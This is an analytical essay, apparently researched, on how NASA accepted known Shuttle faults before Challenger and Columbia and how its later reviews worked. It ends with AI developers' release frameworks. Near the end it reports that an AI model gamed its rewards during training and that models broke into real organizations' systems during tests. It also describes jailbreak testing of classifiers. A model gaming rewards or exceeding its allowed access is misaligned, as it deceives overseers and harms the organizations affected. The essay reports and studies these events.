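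*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, sums up the official charge against managers at Marshall and Thiokol: they "had known (or should have known)" that the booster joints were hazardous. This combines two accusations, that managers concealed a known danger by playing it down, or that they misjudged it. The second is close to Vaughan's view. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) wrote that NASA "minimized" the joint problems in management briefings, which could describe either.

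The two explanations predict different omissions from the review charts. If Marshall was hiding erosion from Houston and Headquarters, its internal charts should show damage that is missing from the charts it sent them, and the worst damage should be the first left out. If people at Marshall had come to see erosion as ordinary, they should have left it out of the charts for their own meetings too.

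The entry "No 61-B flight anomalies" was probably not an attempt at concealment, even though the damage had been reported at the booster project's own review nine days earlier. The Rogers Commission's appendix shows that on 18 November 1985, Lawrence Mulloy had told Level I about the nozzle erosion on 61-A, which was almost twice as deep. A manager who wanted to hide erosion would be unlikely to report the worse case and omit the milder one.

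Mulloy's report on 61-A left out the hot gas that had passed the primary rings in two field joints. This was more worrying than the nozzle erosion, so the omission fits concealment better. However, he had used the same wording six days earlier at the Marshall director's review. The commission also found no mention of the erosion on 51-D in any readiness review, inside or outside Marshall. After the cold launch of 51-C, Mulloy dropped most of the detail at the Marshall director's review, a week before he spoke to Level I.

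These omissions began inside Marshall, which counts against the idea that the center united to hide problems from Headquarters. Mulloy could still have been keeping bad news from his own director, but the simpler explanation is that he didn't think the damage was worth taking time to discuss.

The launch constraint on the nozzle joint is harder to explain this way. According to the Rogers Commission, Jesse Moore, Arnold Aldrich and launch director Gene Thomas did not know about the constraint or its six consecutive waivers. Vaughan writes that "everyone at the agency knew about the two problems and their histories." She is roughly right about the erosion but wrong about the constraint. A reviewer who had heard of those waivers would have had an obvious reason to ask what was wrong with the joint.

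Marshall was also supposed to report constraints to Level II, so Vaughan's finding that managers followed the rules does not cover everything they did. Her finding also depends on how she defined misconduct. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that "rule violations were essential to misconduct, as I was defining it." But a manager can mislead a superior without breaking a rule, by choosing what to leave out. Allinson went further in his criticism because he thought the danger obliged managers to break the reporting rules if necessary. In Vaughan's favor, the Rogers Commission listed a lack of problem-reporting requirements among NASA's faults, so the rules were less clear than a charge of deliberate violation suggests.

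The evidence of sincere belief is better in the Columbia case. A few days after the accident, program manager Ron Dittemore held up a large piece of foam at a press conference and discounted foam as a probable cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. Investigators could test that claim by firing foam at a wing, and they disproved it within months. A manager who had knowingly hidden the danger would have had good reason to say less.

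For the routine reviews, the evidence favors the explanation that managers had stopped seeing a serious problem. That explanation does not excuse Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz's telephone call with Aldrich on the night before Challenger's launch. They knew about a dispute that had lasted for hours and did not mention it, though they may have believed it was over.

Private notes from 1985 would establish concealment if they showed that managers rated the joint as more dangerous than they told the reviews. Recordings of the meetings would also help, because a chart shows only part of what a speaker said. The commission obtained a videotape of Mulloy's February 1985 presentation to Level I only after publishing its main report. For Columbia's flight, investigators had tapes of the Mission Management Team's meetings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) heard Linda Ham rushing toward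 a conclusion she had already reached, which suggests overconfidence more than secrecy.

### Did the reviews test risk or ratify it?

If a review tests risk rather than ratifying what the project has already concluded, it should sometimes overrule the people who present to it. The House committee that investigated Challenger thought the readiness reviews had worked as designed, but it did not expect them to stop a flight over a design flaw that project managers had already accepted.

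NASA did sometimes stop flying because of technical problems. In the summer of 2002, workers found faults during routine maintenance on Discovery, and NASA grounded all the Shuttles four weeks before Columbia's last mission was scheduled to launch. The problems that summer included cracks in the flowliners, metal sleeves inside the fuel lines to the main engines. The CAIB thought NASA had handled these problems well. It also cites delays over cracked balls in the tie rods that braced the propellant lines.

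| Fault | How it came to light | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring, 1999 | A short circuit on STS-93 shut down two engine controllers | Stopped launching and added inspections |
| Flowliners, 2002 | Workers found cracks | Grounded the fleet |
| Booster release circuit, October 2002 | One of two circuits failed at the launch of STS-112 | Planned new cables and a redesign, but kept launching |
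| Bipod foam, October 2002 | A piece hit a booster on STS-112 | Asked for an explanation, but kept launching |
| O-ring erosion, from 1981 | Inspectors found it after STS-2 | Studied it, but kept launching |

Vaughan's claim that NASA "always" halted flights to correct a clear threat is too strong. On STS-112, only the second of two circuits worked to fire the charges that freed the boosters from the launch pad. According to the CAIB, NASA had been warned that another such failure could be catastrophic. Managers thought it extremely unlikely that both circuits would fail, and the Shuttle flew twice more before engineers finished the redesign.

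The CAIB thought that NASA stopped flying for clear threats and kept flying with problems that seemed minor. But the field joint was officially a clear threat, graded Criticality 1, so its grade cannot explain why flights continued. Managers accepted the joint because they believed a calculation showing that erosion would stop before the O-ring failed. They accepted foam loss because they had treated it as a repair problem since the first flight. The flowliner cracks were newly discovered, so nobody could cite an earlier approval.

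This supports Vaughan, but stopping to fix each problem also meant very different delays. NASA was launching again about three months after the flowliner problem grounded the fleet. The booster joint repair planned in 1985 was expected to take 27 months, and the redesign and return to flight took 32 months after the accident. Nobody knew why foam came off, so nobody could say how long a fix would take. NASA may have been more willing to stop flying for problems it knew how to fix.

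The schedule also changed between the flowliner cracks and the foam loss on STS-112. Grounding the fleet used up the last spare time before the Node 2 launch deadline, so managers who had room for a delay in July had none in October. One worker told the CAIB that such pressure probably affected decisions "subconsciously." Comparing the two decisions therefore does not isolate the effect of past approvals.

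A better test would be a fault that NASA had long accepted but could fix quickly. NASA would have kept flying with it if past approvals were what mattered, and stopped to fix it if the time and expense of repair mattered more. The closest example is the morning of Challenger's launch, when waiting for warmer weather would have taken hours or days. Managers launched anyway, which supports Vaughan's explanation. But Mulloy also feared that a 53-degree limit would become a permanent rule, which would have disrupted the schedule much more than one delay.

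None of this shows that the Flight Readiness Review itself tested risk. Maintenance workers discovered the flowliner cracks, and a failure in flight revealed the wiring problem. When NASA's head of safety challenged the foam rationale at the STS-113 review, his challenge led to a new label but no change to the tank. His office held a separate safety review before each launch, but it was not much more independent, because the official who ran it also advised the Shuttle program on safety. The CAIB complained that this official was supposed to assess his own activities.

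A National Academies committee had found a similar weakness in 1988, when it studied how NASA granted waivers for critical parts. It found few consistent criteria for approving or rejecting waivers. Decisions depended almost entirely on the written case for keeping the part, and these cases seemed "biased toward proving that the design is 'safe.'" The committee found no independent, detailed check of them.

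The number of approvals alone cannot show how well the readiness reviews worked, because a good process may fix problems before the final meeting. Inspectors at Kennedy recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections between October 2000 and March 2003. The CAIB did not take this as evidence of nearly perfect work, because managers had discouraged inspectors from formally rejecting anything. For the readiness reviews, it would be useful to count how often the final decision differed from the project's recommendation and how often reviewers demanded a new test or a hardware change. On the O-rings and the foam, reviewers almost always accepted the project's judgment about the design.

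### Did the engineers know enough?

According to the CAIB, by the eve of Challenger's launch nobody had tested how cold affected O-ring erosion. It also wrote that the Shuttle program had not produced good data on how cold affected O-ring resilience, the rubber's ability to spring back. The second statement is misleading, because Thiokol had measured resilience in the spring of 1985. The results were incomplete, but they showed that cold greatly reduced resilience, as the engineers feared.

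The engineers had different amounts of evidence on four related questions:

| Question | Evidence in January 1986 |
|---|---|
| Does cold slow the rubber's return to shape? | Yes, according to laboratory tests at 50, 75 and 100°F |
| Can a cold ring seal under gas pressure? | It did in two tests at 30°F, but in a special fixture |
| Does cold increase erosion in a real joint? | Nobody had run a test designed to find out, and ground firings at 40°F and above had not damaged the field joints |
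| Was damage more common on cold flights? | The information existed, but nobody had put it together |

Each kind of ignorance supports a different explanation. The lack of erosion tests fits Vaughan's account, because people who considered the damage normal gave the work a low priority. The failure to compare flights supports the critics who blame faulty inference, because the comparison required only existing records. The resilience tests support those who blame managers, because Thiokol's engineers had relevant evidence and their superiors overruled them.

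Whether the engineers had enough evidence depends on what they had to prove. Roger Boisjoly could not calculate the chance of failure, but he said he knew that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base." That was a good reason for a contractor to withhold its assurance that the motor was ready, but it did not prove that the joint would fail. The engineers had been pushed to argue for that much stronger conclusion by Marshall's questions and the private meeting at Thiokol.

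Columbia's engineers knew much less about the danger than Challenger's engineers had. They had no tests of large pieces of foam hitting the wing's carbon panels, and managers had canceled the request for pictures. The CAIB suggested that a manager should have said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." The engineers could not have proved this, and admitting it would have shown how little they knew. Better charts might have helped the engineers before Challenger, but they could not have replaced the evidence that Columbia's engineers lacked.

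If Thiokol's working papers showed which launch temperatures the engineers had in front of them that night, they could settle part of the Challenger dispute, though not the question of how much evidence the managers should have required.

### Does the theory depend on hindsight?

Warnings about the part that failed are easy to find after an accident, but it is harder to explain why they deserved more attention than all the others. The CAIB counted 5,396 hazards on the Shuttle's Critical Items List. Of these, 4,222 were Criticality 1 or 1R, and 3,233 of that group had waivers. NASA had left more than 36 percent of those waivers, over 1,100, unreviewed for the previous ten years.

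Almost none of these waived items ever destroyed a Shuttle, so a waiver by itself was a very poor predictor of disaster. This seriously weakens the claim that the waiver on the field joint was an obvious warning. It is less of a problem for Vaughan's theory, because a waiver meant only that a part was dangerous if it failed. Normalization also requires that a part keep behaving in ways its designers did not expect and that people adjust their expectations to match. Counting only the waived parts with that kind of history would give a much better comparison.

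The CAIB found that many hazard reports accepted a danger because of "experience from previous flights." The reasoning that preceded both accidents was therefore common at NASA, and it usually did no visible harm. A little over a hundred flights could not reveal many rare dangers, so this record does not show that the reasoning was sound. But because the reasoning was so common, finding it in the history of a failed part is not enough to explain why that part failed.

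The CAIB was inconsistent about hindsight. It rejected Richard Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because a person playing that game knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's managers did not. The objection is fair, but it does not affect Feynman's main argument, since anyone could have seen before the accident that the designers had not expected the O-rings to erode. Elsewhere the board called the debris strikes on STS-27R and STS-112 "strong signals" of danger, and both times it added "in retrospect." Investigators who judge a signal's strength after they know the outcome cannot use that judgment to show what people should have noticed.

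Vaughan's categories of mixed, weak and routine signals have a related weakness, because together they can explain why people accepted almost any pattern of damage. To make predictions, the theory must also specify which patterns would lead people to stop flying. Vaughan's answer is a clear threat to the vehicle, but researchers would need to measure how clear a threat was without relying on whether NASA stopped flying because of it.

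The choice of cases is another problem. Vaughan extends the idea to drug use in professional sports, the abuse of prisoners in Iraq and the collapse of Enron, all of which ended badly. She warns that people looking back from an accident notice what went wrong and overlook the mistakes people avoided. She also acknowledges that researchers know less about organizations that begin to normalize deviance and then stop. Without those cases, nobody can say how often normalization leads to disaster.

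Some differences between harmful normalization and ordinary learning are visible in advance. Engineers who are learning can explain why a part didn't perform as expected, and they test the explanation before relying on it. They can also say what result would make them stop, and they stop if they get it. In harmful normalization, the standard is loosened whenever a result violates it. The CAIB came close to this distinction when it wrote that engineers "understood what was happening, but they never understood why."

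A decision made just before Columbia's last launch is a useful test of the explanations because it had nothing to do with the accident. A steel ring attached each booster to the fuel tank and had to withstand 1.4 times the greatest load engineers expected. Tests showed that several rings were too weak. According to the CAIB, the chair of a prelaunch meeting lowered the requirement to 1.25 to stay on schedule, after a cursory briefing and without a full technical review.

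| | O-ring erosion | Bipod foam | Attachment rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did engineers understand the cause? | Only partly | No | Yes, the rings were weaker than required |
| What was the limit? | A predicted maximum of 0.090 inch | No dangerous debris | 1.4 times the greatest expected load |
| What happened when the hardware failed to meet it? | Managers said the prediction did not apply | Flights continued | A manager lowered the limit |

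The rings did not cause an accident, but the decision was still bad by the standards above. Engineers might have justified a factor of 1.25, since it left some margin, but nobody did the work to find out. A reviewer could have made that criticism before the launch, so the idea of normalization does not have to depend on hindsight.

A proper test would start with every recurring fault that an organization had accepted by a certain date. Researchers who did not know what happened next would score how well people understood each fault and whether they had moved its limits. They could then check whether the faults with the worst scores later caused more trouble. Two lost Shuttles are too few for such a study, so it would also have to count near misses, emergency repairs and damage beyond what engineers had predicted.

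## Whether reforming the reviews worked

NASA changed its reviews after each accident, so its later flights are a rough test of whether better procedures can stop people from accepting damage they do not understand. The changes made after Challenger did not prevent the loss of Columbia, but the evidence on those made after Columbia is more mixed.

### What NASA changed after Challenger

NASA redesigned the booster's field joint, and the new joint caused no accident in the Shuttle's remaining 110 flights. It also reorganized the people who approved launches. Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures* describes the main changes:

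- Engineers who had attended only the lower-level reviews could now take part in the whole Flight Readiness Review.
- Astronauts moved into management, joined the final review and helped authorize the launch.
- NASA began recording all anomalies so that engineers could follow trends.
- Headquarters took control of the program from Houston and set up a safety office under an associate administrator.

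Each change addressed a failure that the Rogers Commission had identified, but none led NASA to fix the foam problem. Engineers could attend the review for Columbia's last flight, but nobody presented the foam loss there, so they had nothing to dispute. Former astronauts held senior posts, and one of them, safety chief Bryan O'Connor, questioned the rationale for flying despite foam loss in October 2002, but this led only to a change of label.

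The trend data failed because they were incomplete. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), by 2003 NASA's problem-reporting database included only the foam strikes that managers had declared In-Flight Anomalies. Classifying a foam loss as something else could therefore keep it out of the records that engineers would use to find a trend.

### Safety offices that worked for the program

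The Rogers Commission wanted the new Headquarters safety office to have direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA instead made the office responsible for policy and advice, and each center kept its own safety organization. These organizations got most of their money from the programs they were supposed to check. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, criticized this arrangement in 1990 and recommended central funding, but NASA never adopted it.

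The CAIB described the result as a market in which a program's budget determined how much safety work it could "buy." Safety staff lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, so they could only approve the program's conclusions or argue against them in a meeting where program staff nearly always had more information.

Budget cuts made this worse. NASA added safety staff after Challenger, then cut them in the 1990s. When United Space Alliance began taking over Shuttle operations in 1996, it also took over much of the checking. NASA moved from "oversight," meaning direct inspection, to "insight," meaning reviews and statistics, and cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half. From 2001 the program no longer required Boeing, which did the hazard analysis for United Space Alliance, to study dangers to the Shuttle as a whole, such as foam from the tank hitting the Orbiter.

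An outside team that studied the Shuttle in 1999 warned NASA that the program was using past success to justify more risk and that its safety organization was not independent enough. NASA responded by forming another team, which recommended better communication.

The CAIB wrote that in a strong safety culture, safety experts would have had the authority to test the strength of the wing's carbon panels. Independence would have let them order a test, but they would also have needed to suspect that foam was dangerous. O'Connor's Headquarters office, the most independent safety group NASA had, produced the badly flawed estimate of a 99 percent chance that the bipod foam would stay on.

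### The independent technical authority

The CAIB's main organizational remedy was to take control of technical requirements away from the people responsible for the schedule. It proposed an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded directly by Headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or launch dates. The authority would set technical standards, analyze trends and hazards, and independently verify launch readiness. It alone could grant waivers, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly.

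Under the CAIB's plan, these last two powers would have prevented Lawrence Mulloy from waiving the launch constraint on his own project's nozzle joint before the Challenger accident, and Ron Dittemore's board from declining to call the STS-112 foam loss an anomaly before the Columbia accident.

The board based its proposal partly on the Navy's submarine and reactor programs, where separate organizations controlled the safety requirements and rarely allowed exceptions. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial rockets. This is encouraging but weak evidence for independent checks, because the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

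NASA struggled to carry out the recommendation. Before the CAIB's report came out, the agency had begun designing the NASA Engineering and Safety Center to investigate technical problems across its programs. According to *NASA Cultures*, officials then discovered that this was not the authority the board had in mind. Many insiders resisted the board's version because it did not fit their ideas about who should be accountable.

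In 2005 NASA gave individual experts, called technical warrant holders, the authority to set requirements and approve exceptions. Each covered one system, such as the Orbiter, or one engineering discipline. They could not work under a program manager or depend on a program's money. On questions of human safety they had equal standing with the program manager, and disagreements went to Headquarters.

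This system lasted about a year. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, moved the authority into the existing engineering departments, whose chain of command ran through the center directors to him. Before a flight, he wanted engineers to certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the program manager to certify that the program had met them, and safety staff to certify that the manager had complied.

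Griffin's version put the authority closer to the engineers who did the work. It also gave center directors a formal route to the top, which William Lucas, Marshall's director, had lacked on the night before Challenger's launch. But it depended on the centers to carry it out. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2007* (2008) accepted the new arrangement but found progress uneven. Staff at the Glenn center in Ohio understood the system, while those at Dryden in California seemed unsure how to apply it. The panel, which advises NASA and Congress, also found that discussions at readiness reviews had become "open and vigorous, with dissenting views welcomed."

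### The return to flight in 2005

The CAIB had listed 15 changes that NASA should make before launching again. A separate Return to Flight Task Group judged that NASA had met the intent of all but three: stopping the tank from shedding debris, toughening the Orbiter, and inspecting and repairing its heat shield in orbit. These three were the most closely connected with the accident.

Seven members of the group thought that even this result made NASA look better than it deserved. In observations written before the first launch and included in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), they described an attitude of "when you have done your best effort, you are good to go." They saw managers turn mandatory requirements into goals when the work proved difficult. At one review, a senior manager said that items did not have to be certified to fly, and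 nobody at the table contradicted him.

The clearest example was a new limit on debris from the tank:

1. Early analysis suggested that the wing's carbon panels could withstand an impact of 1,500 foot-pounds, so the program made this the limit for the tank.
2. The tank project modified its tanks to meet the limit.
3. Tests then showed that real panels could not reliably survive an impact that large.
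4. By February 2005, the expected debris exceeded what the Orbiter could withstand in almost every case studied, though these cases combined worst-case assumptions that everyone considered unlikely.
5. Officials proposed waiving the requirement for the tank. After some controversy, they proposed an "exception" to it instead, so that no waiver would be needed.

This resembles the earlier history of the O-rings, when managers changed the standard after the hardware failed to meet it. The program also decided not to pursue possible ice damage to two doors on the Orbiter's underside. The official reason was "flight history," meaning that ice had never caused critical damage there.

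The schedule contributed to these problems. Managers moved the launch date about a dozen times, and until October 2003 it was never more than eight months away. Teams therefore chose whatever they could finish soonest, and many engineers said they would have chosen differently if they had known the Shuttle would be grounded for more than two years. The seven also complained that "more people were talking, but not many more were listening" in meetings, and that this openness had not changed how people made decisions.

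Crippen and colleagues did record one important success. Soon after becoming administrator, Griffin forced the program to treat ice from a fuel line on the tank as potentially critical debris, and he delayed the launch to July so that workers could install a heater. Without him, they wrote, the Shuttle might have flown with a known danger that the program had not acknowledged. Griffin's decision was good, but it did not come from the reformed process.

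Discovery launched on STS-114 on 26 July 2005. NASA had removed the bipod ramps that caused the Columbia accident, but a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound came off a different ramp, which NASA had examined and left in place. The foam missed the Orbiter. NASA stopped flying for almost a year and removed that ramp too, a much stronger response than it had made to the foam loss on STS-112.

### STS-121 and the recorded objections

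The next concern was the ice-frost ramps, 37 small pieces of foam covering brackets along the tank. Some had shed foam on STS-114. Engineers believed no piece heavier than 0.2 pound would come off, but Spaceflight Now reported that they could not explain why. One official said something in the physics seemed to be protecting the Shuttle, "but we don't know what that is."

NASA tried to fix the ramps, but a large chunk of the redesigned ramp blew off in a wind tunnel test, while the old design lost only a little foam. Managers therefore had a reasonable argument for keeping the old ramps on the next flight, STS-121, though they could also have waited for a better replacement.

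Many engineers wanted to rate the ramps "probable/catastrophic," meaning that foam from the ramps would probably cause a catastrophe at some point in the program's remaining 17 flights (Harwood, 2006, *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*). Other engineers thought that rating too severe. If "probable" means an even chance over 17 flights, the risk on each flight would be about 4 percent.

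At the readiness review that ended on 17 June 2006, O'Connor and Christopher Scolese, NASA's chief engineer, voted against launching. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that propulsion engineers from Johnson, Kennedy and Marshall also considered the risk unacceptable. Griffin approved the launch anyway. President George W. Bush's administration wanted the space station finished and the Shuttle retired by 2010, and Griffin argued that meeting this goal required some risk to the program.

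O'Connor and Scolese wrote on the readiness certificate that they did not oppose his decision, because the crew of a damaged Shuttle could shelter on the space station until a rescue flight arrived. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said that they wanted the ramps redesigned before the launch but believed the crew could return safely. O'Connor told the Los Angeles Times that the risk of losing the vehicle was unacceptable but the risk of losing the crew was not.

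Their distinction was reasonable, but it depended on the foam not causing a disaster during the climb, the crew finding any serious damage before returning, and a second Shuttle with the same kind of tank launching in time. Damage that nobody noticed would have endangered the crew as well as the vehicle.

| | Challenger, January 1986 | STS-113, October 2002 | STS-121, June 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
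| Did engineers understand the damage? | Only partly | No | No |
| Who objected? | Thiokol, which then withdrew its objection | The head of safety questioned the rationale | The head of safety and the chief engineer voted no |
| Did the top officials know? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What was the plan if the vehicle was badly damaged? | None | None | Inspect it, shelter on the station and wait for rescue |
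| Was there pressure to launch? | Yes, from the planned flight rate | Yes, from the station's schedule | Yes, from the 2010 deadline |

The reforms had improved the flow of information. In 1986 the man who approved the launch had not heard the engineers' objections, while Griffin had written objections from two of his most senior technical advisers. NASA also described the risk more honestly. According to Spaceflight Now, this was the first Shuttle flight with a system that NASA had formally classified as an "unacceptable risk."

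But NASA still launched with damage it could not explain. The review slides (NASA, 2006) list 44 anomalies from STS-114, all with a formal decision. Four of those decisions were temporary and covered only two flights, and two of the four concerned foam from the ice-frost ramps. The time limit was an improvement on the open-ended "action" of 2002, but NASA could still fly the Shuttle before engineers had found the cause.

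The chief engineer and the head of safety could not stop the launch by refusing to agree to it. The CAIB's plan might not have changed this, because an authority inside NASA would still have answered to the administrator. In 2002, a task force had proposed a stronger plan that would give an independent safety organization one of three "keys" needed for every launch.

Discovery returned safely, and so did the next 21 missions. This record is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights by the time of the Columbia accident. At that rate, there was about a 68 percent chance that all 22 later flights would end safely.

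The handling of later damage is better evidence. On STS-118 in August 2007, ice knocked foam off the tank, and the foam gouged two tiles on the underside of Endeavour. Managers again decided to bring it home without repairs, but they had much better inspection equipment and damage models than in 2003. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reported that the damage found after landing closely matched the prediction.

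### Starliner and Artemis

NASA has since approved two other spacecraft for crews after unexplained faults on earlier flights. One was Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built and operated under a NASA contract to carry astronauts to the space station. Several of its thrusters shut down on an uncrewed test flight in 2022, and NASA and Boeing approved the next flight without establishing why.

Astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched in Boeing's Starliner capsule on 5 June 2024 for a mission of 8 to 14 days. More thrusters failed as they approached the space station, and the capsule temporarily lost some of its ability to maneuver. Boeing was confident that it could bring them home safely, but NASA's managers could not predict how the thrusters would behave. In August they decided to return the capsule empty, treating uncertainty as a reason not to risk the crew, which NASA's managers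 had failed to do in 1986 and 2003. The capsule returned after 93 days in space, and the astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule after nine months.

NASA was slower to judge the decision to launch. An investigation team finished its report in November 2025, and NASA published it the following February. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists hardware failures, gaps in testing and certification, and cultural problems among the causes. NASA also declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category, 20 months after the launch. Administrator Jared Isaacman blamed both Boeing and NASA, which had the power to refuse the launch. In remarks quoted in Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*, he said that Boeing had built Starliner but "NASA accepted it and launched two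 astronauts to space."

The Artemis program, which is meant to return astronauts to the Moon, faced a similar choice. Its Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew in 2022, and chunks of charred material broke off its heat shield in more than 100 places, which NASA's engineers had not predicted. After investigating for about two years, NASA announced in December 2024 that during part of the return, gas had built up inside the material faster than it could escape, and the pressure had cracked the outer layer. Engineers had reproduced the cracking in ground tests.

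NASA decided to fly the first crew, on Artemis II, with a heat shield of the same design, but to change the capsule's path through the atmosphere to reduce the cracking. An independent review team accepted NASA's explanation of the cause. Some outside critics, including the former astronaut Charles Camarda, argued that NASA still did not understand the cracking well enough to risk a crew. Isaacman, who had the power to reverse the decision, met with critics in January 2026 before confirming it.

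Four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026 and returned safely. NASA had approved the flight with a known flaw in the heat shield, as it had approved shuttle flights with known O-ring and foam problems, but this time its engineers had first found a cause and tested it. The crew's flight was still the first test of the whole heat shield on the new reentry path.

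## How AI developers approve releases, and which problems they have accepted

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, often release them in stages. Employees use a new model first, selected customers may get it next, and the public gets it last. At each stage the company decides which known faults it can accept. Outsiders have less evidence about these decisions than about those made for the Shuttle, because they rely mostly on the companies' own publications. For the Shuttle, they also have the sworn testimony and internal papers that investigators collected after both accidents.

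### Three frameworks

Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) follow the same basic plan. Each company defines a capability threshold in advance, meaning an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. Staff and outside experts then test each new model for that ability, sometimes on a version without safety training, so that refusals do not hide what it can do.

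If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards. It can limit access, protect the model against theft, and run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers. The company normally publishes a system card with a major release. This is a long report on the model's test results and known faults.

| Company | Latest framework | Who approves a release |
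|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | An internal Launch Review forum |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company experts write a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether releases can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much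 of the danger anyway.

Anthropic's employees can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to retaliate. Outside reviewers, when the company uses them, can publish their disagreements. The policy gives neither group a veto. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed guaranteed access to the complete Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It said some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice an omission.

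OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability, one of which is biology and chemistry and another cybersecurity. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic thought its structure more sensible than the previous version's but complained that the sections on safeguards generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation.

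Google (2026) names the Launch Review forum as the body that approves DeepMind's models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a new section on governance, which the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. The analysis praises the tighter security against theft but argues that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

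### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's releases in the first half of 2026 show the stages in unusual detail. While training Claude Mythos Preview that February, engineers noticed that the model was gaming its rewards, for example by writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

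Early signs suggested the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behavior before letting employees use it widely, because the company wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff began using the model on 24 February.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a small group of organizations that maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the same skills would help attackers if the model were broadly available.

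According to a footnote in the system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic's leaders therefore held back a finished model on their own judgment. This is good evidence that they were willing to forgo sales for safety, but their formal thresholds did not cover the danger that worried them most.

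Anthropic still rated the overall risk of catastrophe as low. It acknowledged that, late in testing, it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate Mythos Preview's abilities and rely too much on monitoring the model's written reasoning. Anthropic noted in a separate risk assessment that its employees were meanwhile using the model heavily for coding and other work.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 organizations to roughly 200 in early June. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing the restriction, the company released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had recently considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

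The public version, Claude Fable 5, was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to the Glasswing partners with some safeguards removed. Anthropic justified the wider release by saying that its new classifiers were "robust enough for a general release." It did not argue that the model had become less dangerous. When the classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

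Anthropic gave several results in support:

- Outsiders who were invited to defeat the classifiers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards.
- In one partner's test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

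The last result was an open problem at launch. In April Anthropic had hoped to release such a model once its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse." In June it wrote that probably nobody could prevent every universal jailbreak, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them on a large scale. This goal is more realistic but weaker. To support it, Anthropic began retaining records of all traffic on these models for 30 days.

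The company was open about wanting to move fast. It deliberately made the classifiers too broad and planned to narrow them later. As a result, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model. The company said that releasing early meant users lost some legitimate answers.

The launch was interrupted for another reason on 12 June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using either new model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

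### Models that entered real systems

According to the June announcement, Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users or helping them do harm, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Seven weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and two other models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic found these three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs, and found a fourth in August.

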